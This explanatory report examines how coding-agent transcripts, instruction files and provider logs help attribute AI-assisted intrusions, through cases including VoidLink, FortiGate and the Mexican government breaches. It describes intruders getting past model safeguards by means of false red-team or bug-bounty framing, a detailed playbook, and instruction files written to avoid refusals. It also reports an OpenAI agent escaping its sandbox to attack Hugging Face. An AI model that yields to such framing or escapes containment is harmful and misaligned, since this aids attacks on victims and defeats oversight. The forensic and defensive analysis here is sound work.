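# Coding Agent Records as Forensic Evidence of AI Misuse

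## What coding agents record and what attribution requires

A coding agent is an AI system that writes code, runs commands and edits files over many steps on a user's instruction. Widely used examples are Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI, Gemini CLI from Google, and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. These programs work on the user's own computer and save files that record the user's requests, the agent's plans, the commands it ran and the results. The provider, the company that runs the model or agent service, can also keep its own logs. Together, these files and logs make up the agent records.

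Developers use coding agents' records to resume an interrupted session or undo a bad edit. Investigators have become interested in these records because intruders use the same agents. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) cites a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that ran an espionage campaign against roughly thirty targets through Claude Code, and a lone operator who combined Claude Code with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to compromise several Mexican government bodies. An intruder who works this way produces a running account of the break-in. How much that account helps identify a culprit depends on which records survive and on what "who did it" means.

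### One session, from prompt to finished code

Take an invented session. A developer opens Claude Code in a project folder and asks it to add a login page.

Two files, CLAUDE.md and settings.json, exist before a session starts. CLAUDE.md is a lasting instruction file that the agent reads at the start of every session as its memory of the project and the user's wishes. The permission settings in settings.json allow or block particular actions. An investigator can treat CLAUDE.md as standing instructions to the agent and settings.json as evidence of how much freedom the user gave it.

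The agent saves the developer's request to disk in both the prompt history and the session transcript. The prompt history is a single file that, according to Anthropic's documentation, holds every prompt the user has typed, with its time and project folder. The session transcript is a step-by-step log of the current session. If the developer has switched on plan mode, in which the agent works out an approach before editing anything, the agent also writes a planning file.

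To open a file or run a test, the model issues a tool call, a structured request that the software around it carries out, and the software returns the result to the model. The transcript records both the call and the result. Anthropic warns that anything that passes through a tool is stored there in plain text, including the contents of files and any password that a command prints. The transcript can also hold the text of the instruction files that the agent loaded, so a CLAUDE.md that the user later deletes may survive inside it.

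In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) studied OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that works much like a coding agent. They installed it on a virtual machine, copied the disk after each action and compared successive copies to see which files had changed. Session transcripts were the richest artefact they found, because the same file held the conversation, the tool calls and any reasoning the model provider had released.

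Claude Code also saves a copy of each file before editing it, and the operating system records when each file was last changed. Pearce notes in *Anatomy of a Claude Code session* that the saved copies cover only edits made with the agent's own editing tools, not files it deletes or moves with shell commands. Security software may fill part of this gap. The security firm Nebulock describes tracing chains of processes in which Claude Code starts a command shell and the shell starts a Python script.

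Git, the standard system for tracking versions of software, keeps only the finished code that the developer commits at the end. *Between the Commits* (2026), a study of a codebase that AI wrote entirely, therefore needed the Claude Code transcripts to find bugs that the agent had introduced, caught with a failing test and fixed before committing. It also found many duplicates in the raw transcripts, because Claude Code records earlier events again whenever it condenses a long session. Anyone counting an intruder's commands has to remove these duplicates first, using each event's unique identifier.

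The provider's server log is the only record here stored off the developer's machine. Chocron and colleagues assume that for each call to the model, the log holds the input, the output, the time, a session identifier and the account. The provider does not see the developer's machine or what the agent does to the outside world. It learns a command's result only because the agent includes it in the next input.

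Nebulock prints a sample transcript entry from Claude Code, which in simplified form looks like this:

| Field | Value in the sample | What an investigator gets from it |
|---|---|---|
| type | assistant | The entry comes from the model's side, not the user's |
| timestamp | 2025-02-20T09:14:32.441Z | Time to the millisecond, in UTC |
| sessionId | abc123-session-id | Ties together all entries of one session |
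| parentUuid | identifier of the preceding entry | The order of events, even where a session branches |
| cwd | /home/user/myapp | The working folder, and often the login name |
| version | 2.1.81 | The release of Claude Code |
| model | claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 | The model that produced the reply |
| content: text | A sentence offering to add authentication | What the agent told the user |
| content: tool_use | Read, /home/user/myapp/src/auth.js | The action the agent requested, and on which file |

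The last two rows differ in evidential weight. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026) points out that a tool log can establish what the agent submitted and what came back, whereas the accompanying explanation establishes only that the agent gave it. In the sample, the agent offers to add authentication, but the action in the entry is a request to read one file. Later entries would have to show whether it added any authentication.

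No field in the sample gives a person's name or an account. However, the login files of Codex and Claude Code may contain account identifiers, according to SpecterOps' *Blacklight* (2026), a survey of the files that agents leave on disk.

### Where the records are, and for how long

Claude Code and Codex both log every session as a structured transcript, which *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) confirms from a large set of real sessions. The file locations below follow *AI Query History and AI App Artifacts*, the guide to IRFlow Timeline, a forensic tool that gathers such files into one timeline. The tilde stands for the user's home folder.

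| Tool | Where the transcripts are | Default deletion on the user's machine |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | `~/.claude/projects/` | After 30 days, with exceptions; prompt history stays |
| Codex | `~/.codex/sessions/`, in folders by date | None known; archived sessions also stay on disk |
| Gemini CLI | `~/.gemini/tmp/`, in a folder per project | After 30 days |
| Cursor | `~/.cursor/projects/`, plus a database, `state.vscdb` | Unclear; user reports differ |

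Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days by default, and the minimum is one day, according to Anthropic's current documentation. Willison (2025), a software developer, complained about the 30-day deletion. Pearce later found that 45 percent of the 556 session files on his machine were older than 30 days and could not say why. He mentions that he has set his own limit to 3,650 days, which may explain the older files.

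The exceptions to automatic deletion matter more to an investigator than the rule. From version 2.1.248 on, Claude Code by default keeps the transcript of any session that the user started or last continued in Anthropic's desktop products, Claude Desktop and Cowork, whatever its age. It also suspends deletion when it cannot safely determine the retention period, for example because a settings file is damaged. According to an earlier version of the documentation, Claude Code deletes old files when it starts. If that is still true, transcripts would stay indefinitely on a laptop where nobody opens the program again. The prompt history never expires, so someone who examines a machine three months after an intrusion may find every request the user typed but no record of what the agent did in response.

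When Gemini CLI deletes a session, it also deletes the session's plans, tool outputs and activity logs, according to Google's *Session management*. By contrast, *Codex CLI Session Lifecycle* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that archiving a Codex session only hides it, and the file remains until someone deletes it manually. When a user deletes a Codex chat in the ChatGPT app, OpenAI may take up to 30 days to delete it from its systems, with exceptions, according to its *How to archive and delete Codex chats in the ChatGPT app*.

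The evidence for Cursor is thinner and comes mostly from users. A reply in the forum thread *Chat history gone after PC restart* states that transcripts are stored locally and that no server copy exists. In *State.vscdb grew from 3.1 GB → 97 GB (macOS)*, a user saw the database grow with no sign of automatic deletion. bluequbits' *Inside Cursor's Agent Traces* suggests that Cursor does delete old chats. Cursor keeps a second database that links each piece of AI-written code to the request behind it, and only 512 of the 581 requests in that database still had a matching chat. The link can therefore remain after the chat is gone, and may be the only record of it left.

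### Five levels of attribution

Attribution means tracing an act to its source. Herbert Lin, in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, separates three things that people mean by it: finding the machine, finding the human being at the keys, and finding the party ultimately responsible. Which of them matters depends on what the decision-maker wants to do. A network administrator who wants to block an attack may need only the machine, while a prosecutor needs a person. Coding agents add two further levels, which gives five:

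1. Model or tool: the AI system that did the work.
2. Account: the customer account under which the model calls ran.
3. Machine: the computer on which the agent ran.
4. Person: the human being who gave the instructions.
5. Sponsor: the organisation or state on whose behalf that person acted.

An invented case shows how little an answer at one level of attribution settles about the next. Someone breaks into a freight company's booking system and leaves a fragment of a session transcript on the server. The fragment includes a model name and a version of Claude Code, which identifies the tool, but a great many people use it. Anthropic searches its logs and finds the session under an account belonging to a bakery in Porto, but a thief had stolen the owner's login months earlier. Connection records lead to a rented server in Rotterdam, where police find the full transcript with a matching session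 identifier, which confirms the machine. However, three people share the server's one password, and the transcript would show the same login name for any of them. Payment records and a seized phone eventually point to a student, who admits typing the prompts but says a stranger paid him for the booking data. He never mentioned the stranger to the agent, so even a complete agent record could not identify the sponsor.

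Real cases need not follow this order. A user who types his own name into a prompt may reveal his identity before anyone has found the machine. Most clues are weaker. A sample Codex session in *Where does claude store conversation history and session data on disk?* is stamped 23:39 on 16 January in its file name and 04:39 UTC on 17 January in the entry inside, which suggests a clock set five hours behind UTC. This narrows the user's likely region if the clock matches the user's location, but anyone can change a clock.

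Chocron and colleagues define "agent attribution" as finding the operator responsible for an agent, but their method identifies only the account. The victim sees the harmful actions without seeing which account is behind them, while the provider can see its accounts but not the harm. To connect the two, an authorised body plants a distinctive signal, in the simplest case a made-up reference code, where the agent will read it. The provider then searches its logs for that signal within a narrow window of time. In the freight case, this would have led quickly and correctly to the bakery. Chocron and colleagues leave the step from account to operator to legal process. Their method also does not work for agents whose operators run the model on their own hardware, because no outside provider has a log to search.

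Agents also complicate attribution at the level of the person, because the human at the keyboard may not have asked for what happened. Gruber and Hilgert propose sorting each action into one of four classes: directly instructed by the user, derived from an ambiguous instruction, started by the agent itself, or indeterminate. They call this work interpretive because it only reasons about traces already found and recovers no new ones. It is difficult because the same request can leave different traces. In their experiments, the same request for a reminder sometimes led OpenClaw to create a scheduled job and sometimes to edit a text file.

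### Authentic, unaltered, complete

At every level, an investigator has to ask whether a record is authentic, unaltered and complete. Establishing one of these does not establish the others.

A record is authentic if it comes from the source it appears to come from. Claude Code's transcripts are plain text protected only by the operating system's file permissions, so anyone with access to the folder can write one from scratch. Internal inconsistencies can cast doubt on a record. For example, Nebulock's sample entry, an illustration with placeholder identifiers, has a time in February 2025 next to a model name that ends in a date in September 2025. In a real case, that mismatch would need explaining. Even a genuine record can be false. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) warns that a record can pass an integrity check even when, for example, the agent wrote that all tests passed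 without having run them.

A second copy of a record makes it easier to tell whether anyone has changed the original. In OpenClaw, a tool call that appears in the running logs but not in the transcript suggests that someone has tampered with the transcript. However, OpenClaw deletes those logs after 24 hours, so investigators can make this comparison only if they obtain the logs before then. Cryptographic methods such as hash chains can expose later edits without a second copy.

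Completeness, meaning that the record omits nothing that happened, is the hardest of the three to establish. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) shows that if an agent's operator leaves an action out before sealing the log, the remaining entries still pass every check. According to the paper, one authenticated action, compared with a full list of what the agent was allowed to do, is enough to refute the claim that the agent stayed within its permissions, but supporting that claim takes independent records that would have caught any violation. Gaps can also occur without anyone trying to hide something. A transcript does not capture changes that the user makes to a file by hand, and OpenClaw does not save the exact text that was in the model's context when it made a decision.

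### Attribution and oversight

Much of the writing on agent logs is about oversight, in which an organisation reviews its own agents. *NovaFabric* (2026), which presents a system for recording agent runs, lists the rules that motivate this oversight: the EU AI Act's requirement of automatic event logging for high-risk systems, the risk management framework of NIST (the US standards institute), and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. A bank that reviews its own agents already knows its accounts, machines and staff. It wants to know what an agent did and whether the agent had permission, and it can design the logging in advance.

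An investigator of misuse usually starts with a known harm and an unknown culprit, and works with whatever records the intruder failed to delete or the provider still holds. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for making multi-agent systems ready for forensic work, observes that logging duties assume that an operator controls its own logs. It also warns that in such systems "the record is produced by the suspects". An intruder has no duty to log anything. A single authentic transcript entry can be enough to connect a machine with an intrusion, whereas a bank that wants assurance that its agents did nothing improper needs complete records.

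One organisation's oversight of its own agents can help another attribute an attack. In 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Chocron and colleagues recount that Hugging Face detected the attack and began to reconstruct it, while OpenAI separately noticed anomalous activity in one of its evaluations. Neither investigation identified the source of the attack until the two were connected.

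## Planning and instruction files found on attackers' servers

Several attackers have left agent records in exposed directories, which are server folders that anyone on the internet can browse. Investigators found planning and instruction files there, along with stolen data and attack tools. These files can reveal an attacker's methods in great detail, but they are less reliable evidence of who the attacker is and how many people took part. VoidLink, which is Linux malware, is the best-documented example, because the security company that discovered it later changed its mind about the size of the team behind it.

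### VoidLink before the leak

In December 2025 the security company Check Point found a small group of unfamiliar malware samples. Its report *Unveiling VoidLink* (13 January 2026) describes a toolkit for taking lasting control of cloud servers. The toolkit has an implant (the program that stays on the victim's machine), 37 plug-ins for tasks such as stealing passwords, and a web dashboard for Chinese-speaking operators.

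At this stage the researchers wrote about "developers" in the plural, whom they judged to be Chinese-affiliated and highly skilled in the programming languages Go, Zig and C. The overall design and thorough documentation led them to infer that the software had a commercial purpose, perhaps as a product for sale or a commission from one customer. They had seen no infections. These inferences were ordinary because well-documented software in several languages usually takes several specialists, but a coding agent can write in all of those languages and produce the documentation.

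Three days later, *VoidLink threat analysis* (2026), from the cloud security firm Sysdig, used the compiled programs alone to estimate a 70 to 80 percent probability of AI assistance. It cited debug messages with perfectly consistent formatting, the placeholder name "John Doe" and the same version suffix on every component. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) later called the AI involvement invisible until the leak, which overstates the case because an analyst could suspect it from the malware. The leak added the name of the tool, the plans and a set of dates.

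### The files in the exposed directory

Check Point Research published its second report, *VoidLink* (2026), on 20 January. VoidLink's developer had used TRAE SOLO, the paid agent in ByteDance's TRAE code editor. TRAE automatically writes helper files that preserve key parts of the user's guidance to the model. The developer apparently copied these files, along with the source code, to a server with an open directory. The full conversation with the agent was not on the server.

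In one helper file, a list of directives in Chinese, the developer told the model to read an existing text file on the control server's architecture, break the design into components, map an existing code repository and deliver a technical roadmap. The developer also told the model not to write code or give technical details of attack techniques, and included a section on legal boundaries and compliance. Someone who found only this file might think the project was cautious and lawful. Check Point Research thinks the developer was probably trying to get around the model's safety rules, but allows that planning before coding may simply have been efficient. Because developers write instruction files for a model whose cooperation they need, what they say there about their own purposes deserves little weight.

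The planning folders contained schedules, design documents, coding standards, progress reports and test reports. The plans divided the work among a Core Team writing in Zig, an Arsenal Team writing in C and a Backend Team writing in Go. Each team had a series of sprints, short blocks of work that end in something testable.

Check Point Research compared the coding standards with the recovered source code. The conventions, structure and even the headers at the top of each file matched so closely that the researchers saw little room for doubt that the developer's agent had followed those rules. The match ties the plans found on the server to this malware, when they could otherwise have belonged to another project. It is weaker evidence of which came first, because an agent can also derive coding rules from an existing program, so the order has to be established from the dates.

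### Working the dates

| Date | Event | Where the date comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 27 November 2025 | Earliest plan, for 20 weeks of work | The developer's files |
| 4 December 2025 | Test report showing more than 88,000 lines of code | The developer's files |
| By about 4 December 2025 | A compiled copy is on VirusTotal | VirusTotal's own record |
| 16 April 2026 | End of a 20-week schedule | Counted from 27 November |
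| 25 June 2026 | End of a 30-week schedule | Counted from 27 November |

Check Point Research says the project was planned to take 20 weeks in the earliest plan and 30 weeks for the engineering effort as a whole. S2W's *VoidLink* (2026), a summary by a South Korean security firm, gives a range of 20 to 30 weeks. Later documents may have extended the schedule, but on either figure the code was months ahead of schedule. Writing 88,000 lines in 30 weeks works out to about 420 lines a day for all three teams together, compared with more than 12,500 a day over the seven days between the two file dates.

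File dates are weak evidence on their own, because whoever controls a machine can set them to anything. VoidLink includes a plug-in that alters file timestamps to confuse investigators, so its developer was familiar with the technique. There is no sign that the developer changed the dates on the plans, but the files themselves can't rule it out.

VirusTotal is a public service that runs uploaded files through many antivirus scanners and records the time of each upload on its own servers. According to Check Point Research, a compiled version of VoidLink had already been uploaded there by the time of the test report. Even a developer who uploaded the file personally could not have backdated that record. The upload therefore shows that a compiled VoidLink existed by early December, long before either schedule ended, even if every date in the exposed directory is false.

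The upload date is only the latest possible date for that build. The claim that VoidLink went from concept to working malware in under a week also depends on a starting date of 27 November, which comes only from the developer's files. The work may have begun earlier, since the directives refer to an existing code repository, and Check Point Research itself believes that the developer gave the model a minimal codebase, which the agent then completely rewrote.

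Cisco's threat-research group, Talos, knows of VoidLink victims from September 2025. It assesses that the leaked plans are for version 2.0, while those victims had version 1.0. If so, the widely reported week of development produced a new version of malware that was already in use.

Elastic Security Labs obtained a separate collection of source code for VoidLink's rootkit, the part that hides the malware from the system's own tools, and analyzed it in *Illuminating VoidLink*. The collection contained at least four generations of the rootkit and ten successive versions of a component that hides network connections. Modules compiled for particular versions of Linux indicate that the rootkit was tested on real systems. Someone still has to run each version and report what failed, even when an agent can write ten of them quickly.

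### Three teams on paper

Check Point Research notes that, taken at face value, three teams with a schedule of more than 30 weeks suggest a well-resourced organisation. An investigator who had only the plans might have mistakenly looked for a company or a state unit behind the malware. The researchers avoided this error because they had been watching the malware itself, which was gaining functions far faster than the schedule allowed. They re-examined the documents and found the rigid structure, consistent formatting and exceptional detail typical of a language model's output. Teams, sprints and weekly reports are standard in software plans, and a model can include them whether or not any staff exist.

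Even if the three teams are discounted, the number of people behind VoidLink is unknown. In January, Check Point Research wrote that a single individual was "likely" responsible. By the end of March, it stated as fact that there was a single developer, citing the same leaked material, and called the teams "virtual". Talos had meanwhile written that development "seems to be split into teams". The speed of development is consistent with one developer using an agent, but also with three developers using an agent each. Separate logins or messages between colleagues would point to a team. Check Point Research reports neither, but the leak was partial, so their absence is only weak evidence of a lone developer.

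The researchers also tried to rebuild VoidLink from its plans. They used the regular TRAE editor, skipped the design stage because the plans already existed, and gave the model the specifications one sprint at a time. The resulting code resembled the real source in structure and content. The plans contained feature lists, acceptance criteria and coding rules, so the model had little room to deviate from them.

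The researchers' rebuild shows that the plans were detailed enough for an agent to build from, and it makes a single author plausible, but it doesn't show who built the original or how. The researchers gave their model the same rules that the original code follows, so some resemblance was likely even if human programmers had written the original. The rebuild also doesn't test the estimate of one week, because it left out the design work and the testing against real targets, and the researchers give no total time for it.

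Check Point Research reached two of the five levels of attribution, the tool (TRAE SOLO) and a machine (the server that held the files). It does not name the underlying model or the developer's own computer. Because SOLO is a paid product, ByteDance may have a customer account on record, but the published findings do not include one. S2W estimates that the developers operate in China, based on the control server and the development environment. The server's location is weak evidence for this, since people can rent servers abroad.

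Talos uses the label UAT-9921 for the people who deployed VoidLink against victims. They had source code for some of its modules, but Talos could not tell how separate they were from the developers. It also could not rule out that the attacks were red-team exercises, in which an organisation has itself attacked to test its defences. The person responsible and any sponsor therefore remain unidentified.

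### Notes from the FortiGate campaign

A second attacker left plans and notes on what went wrong. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), a report from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, describes how the attacker got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in more than 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026, using login pages open to the internet and weak passwords. Amazon's investigators found the attacker's tools on a publicly accessible server, along with AI-generated attack plans, the configurations of victims' devices and the source code of custom programs.

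AWS attributes the whole collection to one person or a very small group, although it remarks that so much custom tooling would typically indicate a well-resourced development team. It had good grounds for thinking the attacker unskilled. The plans included expected success rates and time estimates, but the attacker's own documentation recorded repeated failures because the target had installed its security updates, the necessary port was closed, or the flaw did not exist in that version of the system. AWS concluded that the attacker could not compile custom exploits or repair failed ones. Notes on failures are better evidence of ability than plans are, because investigators may be able to confirm the failures from the victims' systems, but they do not show whether one person or a few kept them.

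CyberInsider's *Hacker used AI to breach 600 FortiGate appliances across 55 countries* summarises a parallel investigation of a server that appears to belong to the same campaign. The server held more than 1,400 files, including folders named "claude" and "claude-0" with saved prompts and task outputs, and a settings file that let the agent run attack tools without asking for permission. AWS mentions at least two commercial AI providers without naming them, while the parallel investigation identifies Claude and DeepSeek. The server's logs show one deployment working through 2,516 targets in 106 countries, far more than the 600 devices that AWS counted. A target list should not be read as a list of victims, because it includes everyone the attacker meant to try.

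AWS describes the attacker as Russian-speaking because of extensive operational documentation in Russian, but other evidence from the same campaign has links to other countries. Team Cymru's *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage* found CyberStrikeAI, an open-source attack tool, running at one of the internet addresses that AWS had published. The tool's developer is based in China and, in Team Cymru's assessment, has some ties to the Chinese government. The server is in Switzerland, according to Team Cymru's data.

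A Russian speaker can download a Chinese tool and run it on a server in Switzerland. An investigator who assumed the attack came from the same country as the tool would have blamed the wrong country's hackers, or even the wrong government. The published evidence covers the tools and the attacker's servers but includes no customer account or name. AWS knows of no link to a state-sponsored group.

### An instruction file without a transcript

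Cisco Talos studied files that attackers' AI tools had left behind. In one case, it recovered the instruction and configuration files, along with the tools, logs and output, but no conversation between the operator and the AI. The operator had exploited React2Shell, a flaw that lets an outsider run commands on certain web servers, and had used AI to turn public research on the flaw into a system for stealing passwords and access keys.

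The instruction file required the agent to start three to five or more research agents before writing code for any new service, and to exhaust every possibility. A separate permission file approved 121 command patterns in advance, including some for testing whether stolen credentials still worked on live services such as GitHub. Approving these tests in advance is strong evidence that the attacker planned to collect credentials.

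Some of the file's content could be checked against other traces. The file mentions an original list of 90 million web addresses. A progress file showed that the system had reached line 18,222,511 of its list, which supports that order of magnitude. Judging by its file names, the collected output came from only 54 targets.

Talos judged with medium confidence that the operator is a French speaker. The file's headings and instructions to the agent are in English, but its working notes are in French, such as "60 clés Brevo uniques" (60 unique keys for Brevo, a bulk-email service). The file also records that the user speaks French through voice input. Talos published no name or customer account for the operator, so the judgement narrows the search for this person without identifying them.

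### How much language can prove

Sysdig and Elastic examined Chinese comments in the same part of VoidLink and drew different conclusions. Both quote a comment that explains why a particular module hides network connections more stably. Sysdig found that the comments were technically precise and showed no signs of machine translation, and listed them as evidence of human expertise. Elastic found the comments throughout the rootkit too much like a tutorial to have come from an experienced programmer. One, for example, explains that a three-line decryption loop performs decryption. Elastic considered this style characteristic of a language model.

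If Elastic is right, the model may have written the fluent Chinese, and fluency no longer distinguishes a native speaker from anyone else. Planting false comments in good Chinese once required knowing the language or hiring someone who did. Now a forger needs only a single line in an instruction file.

The language of AI-written text is still evidence, because models generally answer in the language of the request unless the user asks for another, and operators need working documents they can read. The FortiGate attacker relied on written plans for nearly every step and would have struggled to use plans in an unfamiliar language. The Russian notes are therefore better evidence of what language the attacker reads than of who wrote them. This reasoning applies less well to text that the author expects strangers to see. One variant of VoidLink, for example, contains its rootkit's source code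 with Chinese comments, which any analyst who captures the program can read.

In the French case, the note that the user dictates in French is harder to explain away, because it helps an agent interpret garbled words and would be of little use to someone who typed in English. The use of English for the agent's standing instructions and French for the operator's own records also fits a real user. A careful forger could imitate both details, but would have to think of them first. Talos's medium confidence therefore seems about right, and it would be reasonable to place less confidence in an inference from fluent code comments alone.

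Language is also a poor way to link one set of files with another. Elastic attributed its collection of VoidLink code to the same actor because of matching comments in Simplified Chinese and servers at Alibaba Cloud. The comments are weak evidence because so many programmers write Simplified Chinese. The servers are much more specific, because one of the two internet addresses in Elastic's files is the one Sysdig had decoded from VoidLink's initial loader.

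Correctly identifying an operator's language still leaves many possible suspects. Talos, discussing another operator who wrote in colloquial Turkish, cautions that language alone cannot establish nationality or physical location. French and Russian are everyday languages in many countries, and using either one does not show who paid for an attack.

A unique identifier can bring investigators much closer to a particular person. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes another exposed server, which investigators found in April 2026, where an operator had used Claude Code to work on a React2Shell scanner. The scanner's scripts contained the access token of a Telegram bot that sent an alert for each successful break-in. When the investigators looked up the bot and its destination with Telegram, they found a private chat between the bot and one human user with a public username.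 The chat shows only that this person received the alerts, and others may have helped to run the scanner. The username belongs to a Telegram account, which is separate from any Anthropic customer account, and investigators with legal authority can ask Telegram for the account holder's details.

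## Session transcripts recovered from attackers

Planning and instruction files show what an attacker wanted from an agent. A session transcript also records what the attacker typed, which commands the agent ran and what output they returned. In 2026 researchers recovered transcripts from several intruders. One set led them to a young man in Addis Ababa because he had used the agent for his own affairs as well as for hacking. Another set, from a much larger theft of Mexican government data, covers the intrusion in detail, but nobody has been publicly identified from it.

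### A stolen agent on someone else's server

In June 2026 the owner of a compromised server contacted OALABS, a group of malware researchers. An intruder was using the server to attack other companies. Before cleaning it, the owner downloaded the intruder's working directory. According to OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, the directory held complete copies of Claude Code and Codex, along with more than 1,000 sessions.

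The intruder installed the agents on the hijacked server and controlled them remotely, so they saved their transcripts there. If the server had only relayed traffic, any transcripts would have stayed on the intruder's own computer. The transcripts included the model's reasoning and a notice whenever a safeguard blocked a request. There were so many transcripts that the researchers had Claude write a program, ASF Triage, to help sort them.

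The prompts show how little the intruder contributed. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* describes orders as vague as "recon this", after which Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and collected the data. Finished attack tools would not have shown who did what. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) concludes that an operation's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it. A transcript partly solves this problem because it separates what the user asked for from what the agent worked out.

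The sessions document breaches of at least 14 companies. For each breach, Claude drafted a report on how it had gained access, with an estimate of the data's potential value in dollars. An agent can overstate its own success, so the commands and their results are a better basis for counting breaches than these reports. Nothing in the sessions confirms that the intruder made any money.

The intruder described his work as an authorised red-team exercise, and the safeguards rarely intervened. OALABS found nine policy violations for Claude and one for Codex, so an investigator who read only the sessions with a violation would have seen at most ten sessions. Most of the violations came when the intruder asked how to profit from the data. Those requests are also the best evidence of his intent. Claude produced a list of victims ranked by ransom value, titled "Goldmine". Professional testers also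 say that they have authorisation, but they have no obvious need for such a list.

### Two people's sessions in one folder

The intruder had copied a Claude Code installation that already contained someone else's sessions, some of them months old. When the researchers put everything in order, they found that the early sessions belonged to a software developer who designed websites on a server at Hetzner, a German hosting company.

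The intruder broke into that server on 2 February 2026. On 16 February he copied the whole Claude server to a machine he controlled at Vultr, another hosting company. OALABS Research could date both events because the intruder used Claude in the break-in, and Claude Code saved the transcripts. The two dates sort most of the sessions by user:

| Date of the session | Who could have typed the prompts |
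|---|---|
| Before 2 February | The developer |
| 2 to 16 February | The developer or the intruder |
| After 16 February, in the copy | The intruder |

For the two weeks in the middle, an investigator has to look at the content. The working folder and the task will often be enough to tell website design from a break-in. Spelling may help too. flyingpenguin's *Mythos Buster*, a blog post on the case, quotes a prompt in which the intruder typed "erite" for "write" and "attaker" for "attacker". Such misspellings are weak evidence in a single prompt but more useful across hundreds.

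Someone who assumed that one folder meant one user could have blamed the web developer for 14 break-ins. Other people may be at similar risk, because the working directory also held compressed archives of other stolen Claude installations. Help Net Security takes this as a sign that the intruder routinely reused other people's agents. If a stolen installation still contains a valid login, the provider's log will record the intruder's sessions under the victim's account.

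### A résumé, a home address and a clock

The intruder asked Claude to help edit his résumé, which gave his full name, location, education and LinkedIn profile. If several people shared the installation, an investigator first has to establish which of them made the request, because a web developer might easily ask an agent for the same help. The developer would be ruled out if the session took place after 16 February and appeared in the copy among the hacking prompts. The intruder could still have been helping a friend or planting a false name.

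The other strong clue came from a separate task, in which the intruder confirmed his home IP address to the agent while investigating whether someone had broken into one of his own servers. An IP address is easier to verify than a résumé because the internet provider can check which subscriber had it at a given time. Some providers share one address among many customers, so the check may need the exact time of a connection, which server logs can supply.

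Both clues come from the same directory, so anyone who could write to it could have planted both. But a forger would have had to hide them among more than 1,000 sessions and then rely on the server's owner to save the directory before wiping the machine. The simpler explanation is that the intruder left them by accident. Based on these clues and other evidence, the researchers believe the intruder is a young man based in Addis Ababa. The two clues support that well, but they don't show whether anyone was paying him.

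The hours of activity add much less. The intruder was active from about 10:00 to 20:00 UTC, which flyingpenguin describes as a clean match with business hours in Addis Ababa. In local time, the same ten hours in February look like this:

| Place | Offset from UTC | Local time of the activity |
|---|---|---|
| New York | −5 hours | 05:00 to 15:00 |
| London | 0 | 10:00 to 20:00 |
| Lagos | +1 hour | 11:00 to 21:00 |
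| Addis Ababa, Nairobi, Moscow | +3 hours | 13:00 to 23:00 |
| Delhi | +5½ hours | 15:30 to 01:30 |
| Beijing | +8 hours | 18:00 to 04:00 |

An office day from 09:00 to 17:00 in Addis Ababa runs from 06:00 to 14:00 UTC, so it overlaps with only four of the ten hours in which the intruder was active. London is a better match for office work. Afternoons and late evenings are plausible for a young man working from home in Addis Ababa, but equally plausible for one in Nairobi or Moscow, so the hours don't distinguish between those cities. They count somewhat against Beijing, where the intruder would regularly have had to stay up until four in the morning. Without the résumé and the home address, the hours would leave hundreds of millions of people in the same time zone as possible suspects.

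Careful analysis can extract a little more from the timestamps. The analyst must first remove the developer's sessions and any events that Claude Code recorded twice. An agent can keep working while its user sleeps, so only the times of typed prompts show when a person was awake. A long series of prompts can also reveal seasonal changes. If the prompts stayed at the same UTC hours after most of Europe moved its clocks forward at the end of March, the user would be less likely to be on European time. This test could not separate Addis Ababa, Nairobi and Moscow either, because all three are on UTC+3 all year.

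### The Mexican government intrusions

Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, found another intruder's transcripts online. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that Gambit's researchers were trying out new ways to observe attackers when they came across publicly available evidence of several attacks, including long Claude conversations about breaking into Mexican government systems. Gambit counted 1,088 prompts and 5,317 commands in 34 sessions, or about five commands per prompt and more than 150 per session.

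The intruder, who claimed to be pursuing a bug bounty (a reward for reporting security flaws), told Claude to delete logs and command history. Claude objected: "In legitimate bug bounty, you don't need to hide your actions." The intruder then stopped arguing and gave Claude a detailed playbook, which got past its safeguards. The conversation with the agent still contained the request to delete the logs, regardless of what the intruder managed to delete elsewhere.

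These transcripts are detailed, but they have not revealed the intruder's name. The prompts are in Spanish, which does little to narrow the search because so many people write it. Gambit did not attribute the attack to any group, though its researchers do not believe a foreign government was involved. Anthropic and OpenAI both banned accounts the intruder had used, so the providers traced the activity as far as those accounts.

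The sources disagree even on the number of attackers. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* refers to a small group, while Chocron and colleagues describe a lone operator. Counting sessions won't resolve the difference, because one person can run several sessions at the same time and several people can share a login.

Some of the alleged victims disputed that a breach had happened. Mexico's electoral institute said it had identified no unauthorised access in recent months. The state of Jalisco denied a breach and said only federal networks were affected. The federal tax authority did not comment at first, but SC Media's *Mexico reportedly breached via Claude exploitation* reports that it too dismissed the claim.

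These responses differ in strength. Jalisco's statement directly contradicts Gambit, but an institution can truthfully report that it has identified nothing even after a breach, if the intruder used valid passwords or removed the traces. The best way to settle the dispute would be to look for the transcripts' timestamped commands in the logs of the systems they supposedly reached. A transcript in which a state server returns genuine records is strong evidence of a breach.

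The transcripts may also help establish whether outsiders broke in or staff misused their passwords. *Hackers Allegedly Used AI Platforms to Breach Mexican Government* (Valverde, 2026) reports that Mexico's federal anti-corruption ministry opened investigations into this question. The two can look alike in a victim's own logs, because a stolen password produces an ordinary login. A transcript could show how the intruder got the password, but it would not rule out an insider, since an employee can also use Claude.

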